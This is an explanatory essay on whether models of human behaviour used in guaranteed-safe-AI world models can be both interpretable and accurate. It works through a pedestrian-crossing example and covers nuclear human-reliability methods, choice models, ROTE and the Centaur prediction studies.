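# Can models of human behaviour used in AI safety be both interpretable and accurate?

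## What is a safety world model, and why would it include people?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety that aim to give an AI system a quantitative guarantee before anyone relies on it, roughly as a structural engineer calculates what load a bridge can bear before traffic crosses it. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues defined the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Developers more often test a model by asking it a finite set of questions and counting the unsafe answers, or by asking skilled users to provoke the worst output they can. In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the founding document of a British research programme, Dalrymple objected that such tests can uncover a problem but give little assurance when they find none, because users will put the system into far more situations than testers can try.

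A proof can cover situations that nobody has tried, but it needs a mathematical object to be about. The approach therefore has three parts:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of what would happen in the world as a result of the AI system's outputs.
- The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable, often a limit on the probability of harm.
- The *verifier* is the component that checks, with a proof or a bound, that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model.

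Take a self-driving car coming up to a pedestrian crossing. A neural network, the controller, decides how hard to brake or accelerate. The world model M contains the mechanics of tyres and brakes, the layout of the street, and some account of what the person at the kerb may do. The specification might be that the probability of hitting someone on a single approach stays below one in a million:

$$P_M(\text{collision} \mid \text{controller}) \le 10^{-6}$$

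The subscript shows that the verifier computes the probability inside M. If the real tyres grip less well than the tyres in M, the car may hit someone even though the proof is mathematically valid.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the verifier's result can depend on how M models the pedestrian. Under firm braking (7 metres per second squared, ignoring reaction time), a car needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so braking will not prevent a collision if a pedestrian steps out closer than that. Suppose M gives this a probability of one in 10,000. A controller that holds 50 km/h then exceeds the specification's risk limit by a factor of a hundred, and the car has to slow down; from 20 km/h it stops in about 2 metres. If M instead gives the same event a probability of one in ten million, with the tyres, brakes and street unchanged, the verifier passes the car at 50 km/h.

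### Six levels of world model, and the case for auditing

World models can vary widely in how much they contain and how far anyone can check them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks them on six levels. The right-hand column below applies each level to the crossing. A *probabilistic causal model*, which appears at levels 2 and 3, specifies which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities.

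| Level | What serves as the world model | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data | A controller trained on driving footage |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that generates the next seconds of street video |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models humans have written | A generator that should give weight to published models of how pedestrians judge gaps in traffic |
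| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps drafted with machine learning, that human experts have fully audited | Equations for car and pedestrian that traffic engineers have read line by line |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | Braking distances derived from physics |
| 5 | No particular world model; the specification has to hold in every possible world | "The controller never commands more than a set acceleration" |

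The upper levels do not help much with people. Level 4 is out of reach for the human part of the model because nobody can derive a pedestrian's behaviour from fundamental physics. Level 5 doesn't require a model of the pedestrian, but it only works for specifications about the controller alone. It cannot guarantee that "the car hits nobody", because in some possible world a person leaps in front of the car. The practical options for modelling people are therefore levels 1 to 3, which range from a simulator that nobody can read to a model that experts have checked.

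People need to check the world model because no program can confirm that M matches the street. Proofs can be checked automatically. Dalrymple planned to let black-box AI systems search for proofs and to require a certificate with each one, simple enough for a small trusted program to confirm. A bad proof would fail the check, so nobody would need to understand or trust the system that found it. Because the world model can't be checked this way, Dalrymple called it a "root of trust" and concluded that teams of humans must audit it and that its language must be one that humans understand. The specification needs readable parts too. A verifier can't apply a limit on collisions unless M contains something that people have identified as a collision.

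Skalse, one of the paper's authors, prefers readable models but allows exceptions. In comments on the forum LessWrong, he argued that a proof relative to a black-box model can still be worth having. His example is a chess program that must not lose within a given number of moves. Human testers might miss a strategy that beats it. A second network that has learned only the rules of chess is easier to get right than one that plays well, and statistical methods can bound how often it errs. A verifier can then check the chess program against this second network. Skalse noted in passing that one could also write a perfect model of this world by hand, "excluding the opponent, of course", who is the human part of it.

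### Where people come in

Many harms depend on what a person does, or fails to do, after the AI system acts. A driver may not take back the wheel in time, a patient may double the dose that a program recommended, or an operator may silence an alarm after a week of false warnings. A world model that covers only the system's outputs cannot give a probability for any of these events. The worked examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* include an autonomous vehicle, whose world model needs models of humans, and a household robot, which works among people.

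The paper's passage on such *human models* (the part of a world model that covers what people will do or might do) makes three claims that are easy to run together:

1. A model of human behaviour is unlikely to be both interpretable and highly accurate.
2. Such a model would itself be an AGI system. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system able to do most of the intellectual tasks people can do.
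3. Designers may not need such a model, because they can use nondeterminism: the world model lists a set of possible behaviours without saying how likely each is, and the proof must hold for all of them.

Each of these three claims could be true without the others. The doubt about accuracy can be tested by comparing readable and unreadable models on the same choices and measuring the gap. The AGI claim bears on cost and also on danger, because a safety system that contained an AGI would contain the kind of thing it was meant to keep in check. Nondeterminism could be useful or useless whether or not the doubt about accuracy is right. At the crossing, for example, it may be of little use if a proof that allows the pedestrian to step out at any moment leaves the car unable to move.

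A safety world model might also leave people out. A reader on LessWrong asked how useful a proof is if the real world differs from the world model. Skalse, one of the paper's two joint first authors, acknowledged in reply that useful specifications need a model of the AI system's physical surroundings, perhaps including human behaviour, "though it would probably be better if this can be avoided". The reply, which appears in his list of comments, does not commit his co-authors, but it is broadly consistent with the paper's passage.

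In the forum discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Skalse and a sceptical commenter debated how much a world model must predict, which bears on how often designers can avoid modelling people. The commenter thought that building a readable model good enough to be useful was very likely unworkable, even with vast amounts of AI labour. Skalse answered that the model only has to predict the variables in the specification, over the range of outputs the AI system may produce. Cryptographers prove protocols secure, under stated assumptions, without a predictive model of the people who use them, and a specification such as "the AI will never communicate outside this trusted channel" might need little detail about the world. The commenter replied that a few variables can be as hard to predict as everything else, because anything might affect them.

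Which of them is right seems to depend on the specification. Skalse's answer is convincing for the trusted channel. But for "the car hits nobody", the pedestrian's behaviour affects the outcome, so narrowing the list of variables does not remove the pedestrian. Even the cryptographic proof has a similar limit, because it covers the protocol but not a user who reads out the key over the telephone.

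### What "interpretable" and "accurate" mean

From here on, a model is *interpretable* if a human expert can read, check and dispute what its parts mean and do. *Predictive accuracy* is how much probability a model assigns to what people actually do, measured on data it was not fitted to.

Suppose researchers film the crossing and want to predict whether a person will cross ahead of the car or wait. Model A is a single rule that sets the probability of crossing at 0.8 if the car is more than five seconds away and 0.2 otherwise. Model B is a neural network that takes in the video and outputs a probability of crossing. Four new pedestrians then arrive who weren't in the footage the researchers used to fit the models.

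| Car's distance | What the person did | Probability A gave to that | Probability B gave to that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | crossed | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 seconds | waited | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 7 seconds | crossed | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 6 seconds | waited, looking at a phone | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The usual score is the average log-likelihood: take the natural logarithm of each probability in a model's column and average them,

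$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to what person $i$ did. A perfect score is 0, and a coin toss, which gives 0.5 every time, scores −0.69. Model A scores −0.57 and model B −0.19. Put differently, B gave the whole sequence of four choices about 4.5 times as much probability as A did. (Four pedestrians settle nothing, of course.) The score is more useful here than a count of correct guesses because a safety specification is a statement about probabilities, and the logarithm punishes misplaced confidence: a model that gives 0.01 to something that then happens loses 4.6 on that one case.

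Model B is more accurate, but a traffic engineer can question Model A's assumptions. She can object that five seconds is too short for someone with a walking frame, change the number, and see how that affects the car. With Model B, she can only see that it did better on the fourth pedestrian. The network may have responded to the phone, or to a coat colour that happened to be common among people who waited.

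A model can also have a high average score and still be wrong about the probability that a safety guarantee depends on. Suppose people step out in the last 14 metres once in 10,000 approaches, and a model puts the figure at one in 100,000. That mistake lowers the model's average log-likelihood by about 0.00014, which few comparisons would detect, but it makes the collision probability in the proof ten times too small.

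Interpretability also has no sharp boundary. Skalse counts a large collection of simple heuristics as interpretable if each one is intelligible. He suspects that much of human thinking could be written as a readable program, wherever people can explain their reasoning, but expects that in practice a competitive system would have to keep some unreadable components. These remarks concern programs that perform tasks, which is different from predicting people. Someone may be able to explain how they solve a maze and still be hard to predict when deciding whether to cross a road.

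### What became of the approach

The largest test of these ideas described here is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59m programme backed by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research. Dalrymple initially directed the programme, which began work in mid-2024. He planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would model the consequences of another system's actions and let that system act only within agreed limits. One strand of the programme would build the modelling language and proof tools, another would do the machine learning, and a third would apply the results.

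Dalrymple wanted the early applications to be "known in principle", meaning that the main difficulty should not be a lack of scientific consensus or good measurements, and "predictable in principle", meaning that small differences at the start should not lead to very different outcomes. Balancing an electricity grid meets both criteria fairly well, while an individual's next decision often meets neither. The criteria therefore favour domains where people matter less or appear only in aggregate, as demand for power or medicines. They did not exclude people entirely, since the list of candidate areas included robots in human environments and the epidemiology of infectious disease. Dalrymple warned in a footnote that if the method were applied to crime or social outcomes, even a fully transparent model could encode bias in ways that are hard to notice.

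In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand. Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, and many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop would probably arrive without it. ARIA moved the £18m set aside for that work into the tools. Nora Ammann then succeeded him as director, and he became technical adviser. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann made cybersecurity the initial focus and gave another reason for the change: international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. ARIA also dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems, and has since put £22m into eight cybersecurity projects.

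Neither director gave the difficulty of modelling people as a reason for the change of course, so the change isn't evidence for the paper's doubt. But the money now goes first to a domain where a proof can often avoid predicting what people will do. In its call for proposals, ARIA asked for security proofs under "clearly stated threat models", which specify what an attacker is able to do but not what the attacker will choose to do. Robots in human environments, hospital triage and epidemiology remain on Ammann's list of possible later domains. However, the programme is due to end in late 2027, and she left open whether there will be another call for applications before then.

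## In what ways can people be represented in a world model?

A woman stands at a kerb, facing a red pedestrian signal, as a car approaches. In the next second she will either wait or cross, and the part of the world model that represents people must assign probabilities to those outcomes, or at least list them. Designers can write that part in several different ways. The kerb numbers below are illustrative, but the figures for nuclear control rooms and simulated households come from settings where researchers have compared predictions with behaviour.

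### A fixed error rate

The shortest model of a person is a single number, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance that a pedestrian steps out in front of a car. Nuclear engineers rely on such numbers to estimate the risk of an accident. They need the probability that control-room staff will fail at a necessary step, and they call the methods for estimating it *human reliability analysis*.

Analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use a method called SPAR-H. Boring and Blackman of Idaho National Laboratory explain that the analyst multiplies a preset error rate by factors for the circumstances. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) gives a preset rate of 0.001 for simple actions such as pressing a button or turning a dial. Eight circumstances can change the result: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of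 the controls, fitness for duty, and work processes. Another method, THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), gives error rates for the steps operators carry out after a diagnosis, and many analysts borrow its rules for how one failure affects the chance of the next.

Carried over to the kerb, the calculation would look like this:

$$P(\text{steps out}) = 0.001 \times m_{\text{stress}} \times m_{\text{time}} \times m_{\text{training}}$$

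If the pedestrian is late for a bus (×2), has only a moment to look (×5) and is a child with little experience of traffic (×3), the result is 0.03. (Multiply enough factors together and the product passes 1, so SPAR-H scales the result down when an analyst applies more than three.)

An auditor can dispute every number in that line, but choosing the numbers takes a lot of judgement. For available time, the SPAR-H analyst picks one of five levels, from "inadequate" to "expansive", and Whaley and colleagues concede that the upper three can't be sharply separated. Lack of time also causes stress, so an analyst who penalises both may count one cause twice. The guidance allows penalising both only if each factor drives performance in its own right.

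Two large studies have compared such predictions with what crews did. In one, *The International HRA Empirical Study* (NRC, 2014), fourteen licensed crews faced accidents in a full-scope simulator at Halden in Norway, and thirteen teams of analysts predicted how likely the crews were to fail at defined tasks. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, the staff who scored the crews did not know the predictions, and the assessors reviewed the predictions before they saw any results.

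In one type of accident, a tube ruptures in a steam generator, and the crew has to work out which generator is leaking and isolate it. Every crew managed this in the simple version. In a harder version, the radiation readings on the steam side also failed, and 7 of the 14 crews did not manage it.

The analysts' predictions for a single tube-rupture task typically spanned about a factor of 100, even after the assessors set aside the highest and the lowest. For a second type of accident, loss of the water supply to the steam generators, the factor was ten or slightly more. No method was reliably cautious, since the same method could give some of the highest probabilities for one task and some of the lowest for another. As a group, the predictions put the harder tasks roughly in the right order, but many were too low for the hardest. One team gave a failure probability of 0.025 to a task at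 which every crew failed.

That team had assumed crews would understand the situation once they were following the right procedure, so it left diagnosis out of the calculation. A reader of the analysis could find this omission and object to it. The team's predictions improved when it included diagnosis for the water-supply accidents, although by then it had also seen the earlier results.

The study had too little data to test low probabilities. When none of 14 crews fails, the 90% interval for the true failure probability runs from about 0.0001 to 0.13, so two predictions that differ by a factor of a thousand can both fit. The results could show that an analyst had wrongly called a common failure rare, but they couldn't confirm that a failure was rare. Safety specifications usually depend on claims that a failure is rare.

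In the international study, nearly every team used a different method, which made it hard to tell a weak method from a weak analyst. In the follow-up, at an American plant's simulator, nine teams shared four methods and could visit the plant and interview its trainers, but only four crews took part. In its final report on the follow-up, the NRC found less spread than at Halden but still significant disagreement on every task. Bye, Dang and colleagues report in *Overview and Preliminary Results of the U.S. Empirical HRA Study* that teams using the same method mostly came within a factor of ten of each other. All nine teams rated the same task easiest, but their estimates of its failure probability differed by up to a factor of a thousand.

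All four crews failed the hardest task, which was to stop the reactor's coolant pumps and start a backup pump within minutes, amid other faults. Every team assessing the task underestimated its difficulty, except the two that used a method called ASEP. At least two of the teams that underestimated it had accepted an instructor's assurance that the crews would find it easy.

Agreement between teams could also be misleading. The NRC found cases in which teams using the same method reached similar probabilities for significantly different reasons. An auditor can discover this when the reasoning is readable, but not by looking only at the final probabilities.

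Unlike pedestrians, control-room crews train together and follow written procedures, so there is little reason to expect experts to judge pedestrians' behaviour more accurately than crews'. But cameras can record far more pedestrians than a simulator can record crews, so the designer may be able to count how often people step into the road instead of relying on judgement. That rate applies to the mix of people and conditions in the footage. It gives the same probability for a woman watching the car and a man reading his phone, unless someone adds a factor for phone use.

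The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, partly represents what happens inside the person. According to the NRC, the analyst divides an action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams, and asks how each could fail. The NRC drew on simulator records, operating data from nuclear and other industries, published experiments and expert judgement for the underlying numbers.

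### A noisily rational chooser

A second kind of human model starts from what the person wants. It gives each action $a$ a utility $U(a)$, a number for how much she values it, and assumes that she usually, but not always, picks the better one:

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta U(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta U(a'))}$$

The parameter β sets how reliably she chooses the action with the highest utility. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always takes the best action. If U(wait) = 2 and U(cross) = 1, the probability that she crosses is 0.27 at β = 1 and 0.05 at β = 3, so mistaking one value of β for the other changes the prediction more than fivefold.

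The designer needs enough records of people's choices to estimate the utilities and β. An auditor has very little to read, which is part of the model's appeal, and can question whether crossing should be worth half as much as waiting.

The model's relative error grows as the event gets rarer. With two actions, the model gives crossing a probability of one in 10,000 when β times the gap between the utilities is about 9.2. If the true product is 10% smaller, people cross 2.5 times as often as the model predicts. When the predicted probability is one in ten million, the same 10% error means people cross five times as often as predicted.

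The prediction also depends on how the designer divides up the actions. If "cross" is split into "walk across" and "run across", each with a utility of 1, the probability that she crosses at all rises from 0.27 to 0.42 at β = 1, even though nothing about the woman or the street has changed. An auditor therefore has to check the list of actions as well as their utilities.

Designers can also use the formula in reverse, to infer from people's choices what they want. This is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, and it matters for AI safety because a safety specification may refer to people's preferences. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* warns that most sources of data cannot identify those preferences uniquely, however much data there is.

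Suppose pedestrians cross 5% of the time. A model in which the utility of waiting is 1 higher than that of crossing, with β = 3, fits that figure. A model with a gap of 3 and β = 1 fits it equally well, because the formula uses only the product of the two numbers. The two models make different predictions when conditions change. If rain makes waiting one unit less attractive, in units that both models share, the first model predicts that 50% will cross and the second predicts 12%.

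An even stranger model also fits the data. If crossing has the higher utility and β is negative, the model describes a woman who would like to cross but tends to pick the action she likes less. She still waits 95% of the time, like everyone else in the data, so her choices alone cannot rule this model out. The designer has to assume that people tend to choose what they prefer, and a verifier cannot check that assumption against the records of choices.

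The formula is often wrong about how people choose, and then the inferred preferences can be wrong even when the average prediction is right. Suppose pedestrians who have seen the car cross 5% of the time (a gap of 1 at β = 3), but one pedestrian in five has not seen it and crosses 95% of the time, so 23% cross overall. A designer who knows that β is 3 but leaves out inattention will infer a gap of only 0.4 and conclude that people mind the car less than they do. The fitted model matches the overall rate. But if the car sounds its horn and everyone looks up, the true rate falls to 5% while the model still predicts 23%, because it has no variable for whether a person has seen the car.

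### A program with beliefs, goals and habits

A program can have a variable for that. In a *probabilistic program*, some lines draw a random value, and running the program many times gives the probability of each outcome. The pedestrian might look like this:

```
sees_car   = true with probability 0.4 if on_phone, else 0.9
in_hurry   = true with probability 0.3
obeys_red  = true with probability 0.6
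judged_gap = true gap in seconds + random error (s.d. 1 second)

if signal is red and obeys_red:      wait
else if not sees_car:                cross
else if judged_gap > (4 if in_hurry, else 6):  cross
else:                                wait
```

The first line stands for a belief, the second for a goal and the third for a habit. With the signal on red and a car two seconds away, the program gives a probability of about 0.04 that the woman crosses, or 0.24 if she is on her phone. If the horn makes her see the car, the probability falls to 0.003. If the lines describe the right causes, the program can give a reasonable answer about the horn even if nobody sounded one while the researchers were filming.

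A designer can estimate each line separately, for example from one study of where people look and another of how they judge gaps. An auditor can also challenge each line separately. But the program assumes that the random draws are independent, and no line states this. It therefore gives a probability of 0.04 (0.4 × 0.1) that a pedestrian disregards the signal and has not seen the car. If the people who don't look are the same people who disregard signals, the true probability is 0.10. The program may also lack a line it needs, such as one for a parent running after a child.

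Programs can express more than a formula with two utilities. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) reports a view from cognitive science that much of human thinking resembles writing and running code, and that programs represent knowledge more flexibly than logical formulas or diagrams of linked variables. But writing them by hand is slow. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* doubts that people can write accurate enough models of something as complex as human users entirely by hand, and suggests that large language models could write the programs. The results might be readable by default, because language models learn from code that people wrote for other people. The paper expects predictive accuracy to be one of the main difficulties.

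Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, tried something close to this. They argue that people follow scripts in much of everyday life. To predict someone at a crosswalk, one seldom needs to work out her destination or her state of mind, since "wait for the green light, then go" will do. Their method, ROTE, has three steps:

1. A language model receives a record of what someone has done so far and writes many short Python programs that might explain it.
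2. The method gives each program a weight according to how well it predicted the recorded actions. A program predicts one definite action at each moment. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides the small remainder ε among the other actions.
3. It runs the programs with the highest weights and averages their predictions for the next action, so that more credible programs count for more.

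Suppose the language model has written two programs for the woman at the kerb, with equal starting weights. In the first she obeys the signal, and in the second she ignores it and crosses whenever the nearest car is more than five seconds away. She then waits at a red light twice, although the nearest car is seven or eight seconds away. With ε = 0.1, each observation favours the first program by nine to one, so after two of them it has 99% of the weight. The method has learned something specific about her from very little data, in a form anyone can read.

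If a car comes within two seconds while the signal is red, both programs predict that she will wait, so the probability that she crosses is ε, or 0.1, however long the camera has watched her. The collision probability in a safety proof would then depend mainly on ε, which appears in neither program, just as it depended on β in the noisily rational model. A designer who wanted to use ROTE for a guarantee would need separate evidence for the value of ε, and that evidence would have to come from the rare occasions when people don't follow their own scripts.

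Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a simple grid world, where agents move coloured blocks, and in a simulated household. They report that ROTE was up to 50% more accurate than rival methods, including *behaviour cloning*, which trains a neural network to imitate recorded actions. They also recorded people playing in the grid world and found that ROTE predicted the players' actions about as well as other people did.

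This is encouraging for readable models, with some reservations. The main grid-world test used ten agents that the researchers had written as small programs, which suits a method that looks for small programs. The household test is a better check in this respect because language models controlled its agents. Both settings are less varied than a real kerb, and predicting the most likely next action is easier than estimating the chance of an unlikely one.

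Auditing also takes a different form, because ROTE generates new programs for each person as it observes them acting. Experts can't approve these programs in advance, as they could the eight lines above, but they can read a sample afterwards or test whether the language model tends to produce sensible ones. Researchers also write such programs by working backwards from a neural network that already predicts well.

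### A learned simulator

The remaining approach is to learn the description from data. A designer collects footage of many crossings and trains a neural network to predict what happens next, without having to decide in advance whether phones, hurry or habit matter. The resulting model is a long list of numerical weights, none of which stands for anything a traffic engineer would recognise.

It needs much more data than the other three. Jha and colleagues used about 900 recorded sequences from ten agents, all following fixed rules, for the behaviour-cloning network in their grid world. ROTE starts from a single sequence, although it relies on a language model already trained on a great deal of text and code. A street has far more than ten kinds of pedestrian, and the dangerous ones are rare in any footage. If nobody steps out in n recorded approaches, the 95% upper confidence limit on the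 probability that someone will is roughly 3/n. A limit of one in ten million therefore requires about 30 million approaches without an incident, all recorded in conditions like those in which the car will drive.

That arithmetic applies to every human model, but a readable one can calculate the probability of a rare event from the probabilities of more common ones, such as not looking and disregarding the signal, and an auditor can question how the designer combined them. The auditor can only experiment on the network. She can edit the phone out of a video and see whether the prediction changes, or compare predictions with outcomes on new footage. These checks are useful, but they cover only the situations she thought to try.

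A neural network's characteristic failure occurs when the street no longer resembles its training footage. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that many machine-learning methods give confident wrong answers in unfamiliar situations. A network trained on a street with a working signal may have seen no examples of what people do when the signal breaks, and may still give "wait" a probability of 0.99. In theory, one remedy is to keep every explanation that fits the data, weight each by its credibility, and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. Doing this exactly usually takes far too much computation, so the paper suggests approximations. Such networks have a much stronger record on behaviour that does resemble their training data.

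The learned simulator is at level 1 on the scale of world models. Error rates, utility formulas and hand-written programs can reach level 3 if experts audit them fully. A method like ROTE, which generates programs, is closer to level 2, where people test the generator but do not read every model it produces. The scale ranks how much assurance a kind of model would give if it succeeded, so a model's level is not evidence that it is accurate. The analysis that gave a failure probability of 0.025 to a task every crew failed was as readable as any other. A fifth option is nondeterminism, which here means listing the possible behaviours, waiting and crossing, without giving either a probability.

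## How accurately can black-box models predict what people do?

A learned simulator is hard to read, so a designer would choose one for its accuracy. Researchers have measured the accuracy of such *black-box models* mainly on psychology experiments, where thousands of people answer the same questions and a computer records every choice. People are not fully predictable, so the scores are hard to interpret without a benchmark. A model that gives people's choices an average probability of 0.6 might be poor, or it might be as good as any model could be.

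### The noise ceiling

Suppose the woman at the kerb crosses on 30% of the occasions that look identical to the camera. The best a model can do is to give crossing a probability of 0.3 every time. Its average log-likelihood is then

$$0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.7 \ln 0.7 \approx -0.61$$

and no amount of data or computing power will improve it. The *noise ceiling* of a dataset is this best attainable accuracy, given the randomness in people's responses.

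Most studies of choice prediction drop the minus sign, so that lower scores are better, and report the result in *nats*, the unit that natural logarithms produce. A score of $L$ nats converts to an average probability of $e^{-L}$. A coin toss (0.69 nats) converts back to 0.5, and a score of 0.528 nats is about 0.59. (The average is geometric: a model with that score did as well as one that gave a probability of 0.59 to every choice people made.)

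The ceiling on accuracy depends on what the model can observe. If a pedestrian crosses mostly when she is on her phone, giving the model camera footage that shows the phone raises the ceiling. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024), a paper on brain data, explains that a better model may exist if the best one tested falls short of the ceiling, but that researchers may need better measurements if it reaches a low ceiling.

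Nobody can observe the ceiling directly, so researchers estimate it, often by repeating the measurement. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes how this works for brain recordings. Researchers present the same stimulus $n$ times and treat each recording as a fixed signal plus independent noise. They compare the average of half the recordings with the average of the other half, then correct for the fact that each half is noisier than the whole. If the signal has variance $\sigma_s^2$ and the noise $\sigma_\eta^2$, a perfect model's predictions would correlate with the average recording at

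$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_\eta^2/n}}$$

When the noise has four times the variance of the signal, the best possible model would reach a correlation of 0.45 with a single recording and 0.89 with an average of sixteen. A model can therefore predict averages very well even when no model could predict single responses well, and a self-driving car at a crossing has to deal with a single response. Averaging repeated responses also works less well for choices, because people may remember their earlier answer.

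Another method estimates the ceiling from other people's answers. *Controversial stimuli* (2019), a study of image recognition, predicted each participant's answers from the average of everyone else's. This gives a lower limit, because the true model should do at least this well. The upper limit came from the single set of predictions that best fitted all the participants, including the one being predicted. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) sets lower and upper limits on its ceiling in a similar way.

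Both studies scored models by correlation, but the same idea works for scores in nats. Suppose ten people watch the same clip of a street, and seven say they would wait. A model fitted to all ten gives waiting a probability of 0.7 and scores 0.61 nats, which is too favourable. Predicting each person from the other nine scores 0.74, which is too harsh. With a hundred people and the same proportions, the two scores are 0.61 and 0.62, so the ceiling is known much more precisely.

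This method assumes that a model makes the same prediction for everyone. A model given data on fifty of a person's past choices can adapt to that person and do better than the estimate.

Researchers can also train a large network on many choices and treat its score as an estimate of the best score any model could reach. Kuperwajs and colleagues did this in 2023 with 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players of a four-in-a-row game, according to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026). Such a score shows only that behaviour is at least that predictable, since a better network might predict it more accurately.

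### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, set out to predict behaviour in any experiment that can be put into words. They collected 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices, and transcribed them into text. The tasks in this dataset, Psych-101, include choosing between gambles, learning which slot machine pays best, remembering digits and sorting shapes into categories. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions and what the person saw, chose and was told on every trial.

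They then created Centaur by *fine-tuning* Llama 3.1 70B, an open 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta, which means they continued its training on the new data. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained small added components, called adapters, with only 0.15% as many parameters. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

For the main test, they trained on 90% of the participants in each experiment and predicted the choices of the other 10%. They compared Centaur with the original Llama and with 14 *cognitive models*, small models in which most parameters, such as a learning rate, have a psychological meaning. Averaged over responses, Centaur scored 0.44 nats, the cognitive models 0.56 and Llama 0.58. These scores correspond to average probabilities of 0.64, 0.57 and 0.56.

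Binz and colleagues report that Centaur outperformed the cognitive model in all but one experiment, but the table in their preprint, *Centaur* (2024), shows that it did worse in two. One was the horizon task, which tests how much people explore when choosing between two slot machines. The other was a grammar test, where the "cognitive model" was a lookup table of how often people gave each answer at each point in the test.

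The comparison probably overstates how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model, because Binz and colleagues fitted each cognitive model with one set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur could pick up a person's habits from the transcript so far. On a large set of choices between gambles, the cognitive model scored 0.66 (lower is better), barely better than a coin toss, and Centaur scored 0.43.

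The researchers also estimated a noise ceiling for two experiments, one on gambles and one on choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. Centaur substantially exceeded both estimates, which would be impossible if they were true ceilings. According to the preprint, this happened because the standard estimate ignores context, while Centaur uses patterns across a person's choices. When the researchers had Centaur predict each response separately, it reached only about half the estimated ceiling and did no better than the cognitive models.

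That result matters at a crossing because a car usually has no record of a pedestrian's earlier decisions. Binz and colleagues made this check in only two experiments, and in both, Centaur, with its 70 billion parameters, lost its advantage over formulas with only a few. The check may put Centaur at a slight disadvantage, since it was trained on whole sessions rather than isolated questions.

They also tested Centaur *out-of-distribution*, in situations unlike those in its training data:

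| New experiment | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planning task with a new cover story (magic carpets in place of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines, where the closest training task had two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions based on a law-school admission test | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The cognitive model did badly on the task with three slot machines, where guessing scores 1.10. The researchers had taken its parameters from the two-machine task without refitting them. The logic questions are closer to Psych-101 than they seem, because they come from the same 2021 paper as its grammar test.

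A world model also has to run forwards, with each simulated choice affecting the next. This is harder than predicting one choice at a time, because small errors can build up. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur this way by feeding its own responses back into it, and it passed on three tasks. On one of them, the horizon task, it earned an average reward of 54.1, against 52.8 for people, and explored about as much as they did.

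### Smaller models, and eighteen new experiments

Oh and Gobet studied how much of this accuracy depends on model size. They trained fourteen models of 135 million to 14 billion parameters on the same Psych-101 transcripts, with the same division of participants. They started from base models rather than the versions developers have trained further as assistants, which other researchers have found to be less like people. Their main comparisons use eight models, five from Qwen3 and three from Llama, because these could all read equally long transcripts.

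On held-out participants, the eight models scored between 0.509 and 0.537 nats, or average probabilities of 0.60 to 0.58. Centaur scored 0.524 when Oh and Gobet reran it. (They gave 38 tasks equal weight, while Binz and colleagues averaged over responses, so this figure can't be set beside the earlier 0.44.)

Fine-tuning improved predictions about ten times as much as increasing model size did. It improved the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, from 0.731 to 0.528 nats. Moving up to the 14-billion-parameter version gained only another 0.019 nats.

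The model size needed to match Centaur depended on the adapters' *rank*, which sets how many new parameters training can adjust. Matching Centaur took a model with 8 billion parameters at rank 4, but only 0.6 billion at rank 32 or above. At rank 64, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.513 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.520. Centaur used rank 8 and a compressed version of Llama, so a 70-billion-parameter model with higher-rank adapters might do somewhat better than 0.524.

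More data of the same kind would not help much either. As Oh and Gobet repeatedly doubled the training data, the largest model's gain from each doubling shrank from 0.016 to 0.008 nats. The models seem to be close to the limit of their accuracy, and the researchers suggest using them to estimate how predictable people are in these experiments. But they acknowledge that the models all learned in the same way and may have missed the same patterns.

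If this is close to the true ceiling, a lot of human behaviour in these experiments is unpredictable from the transcripts. One way to see this is to rescale the scores so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction:

$$\frac{\ln k - L}{\ln k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of options and $L$ is the score in nats. The eight models averaged 0.45 to 0.48 on this scale. They scored best on memory tasks, at nearly 0.6, and only about 0.3 on planning several steps ahead and on learning categories.

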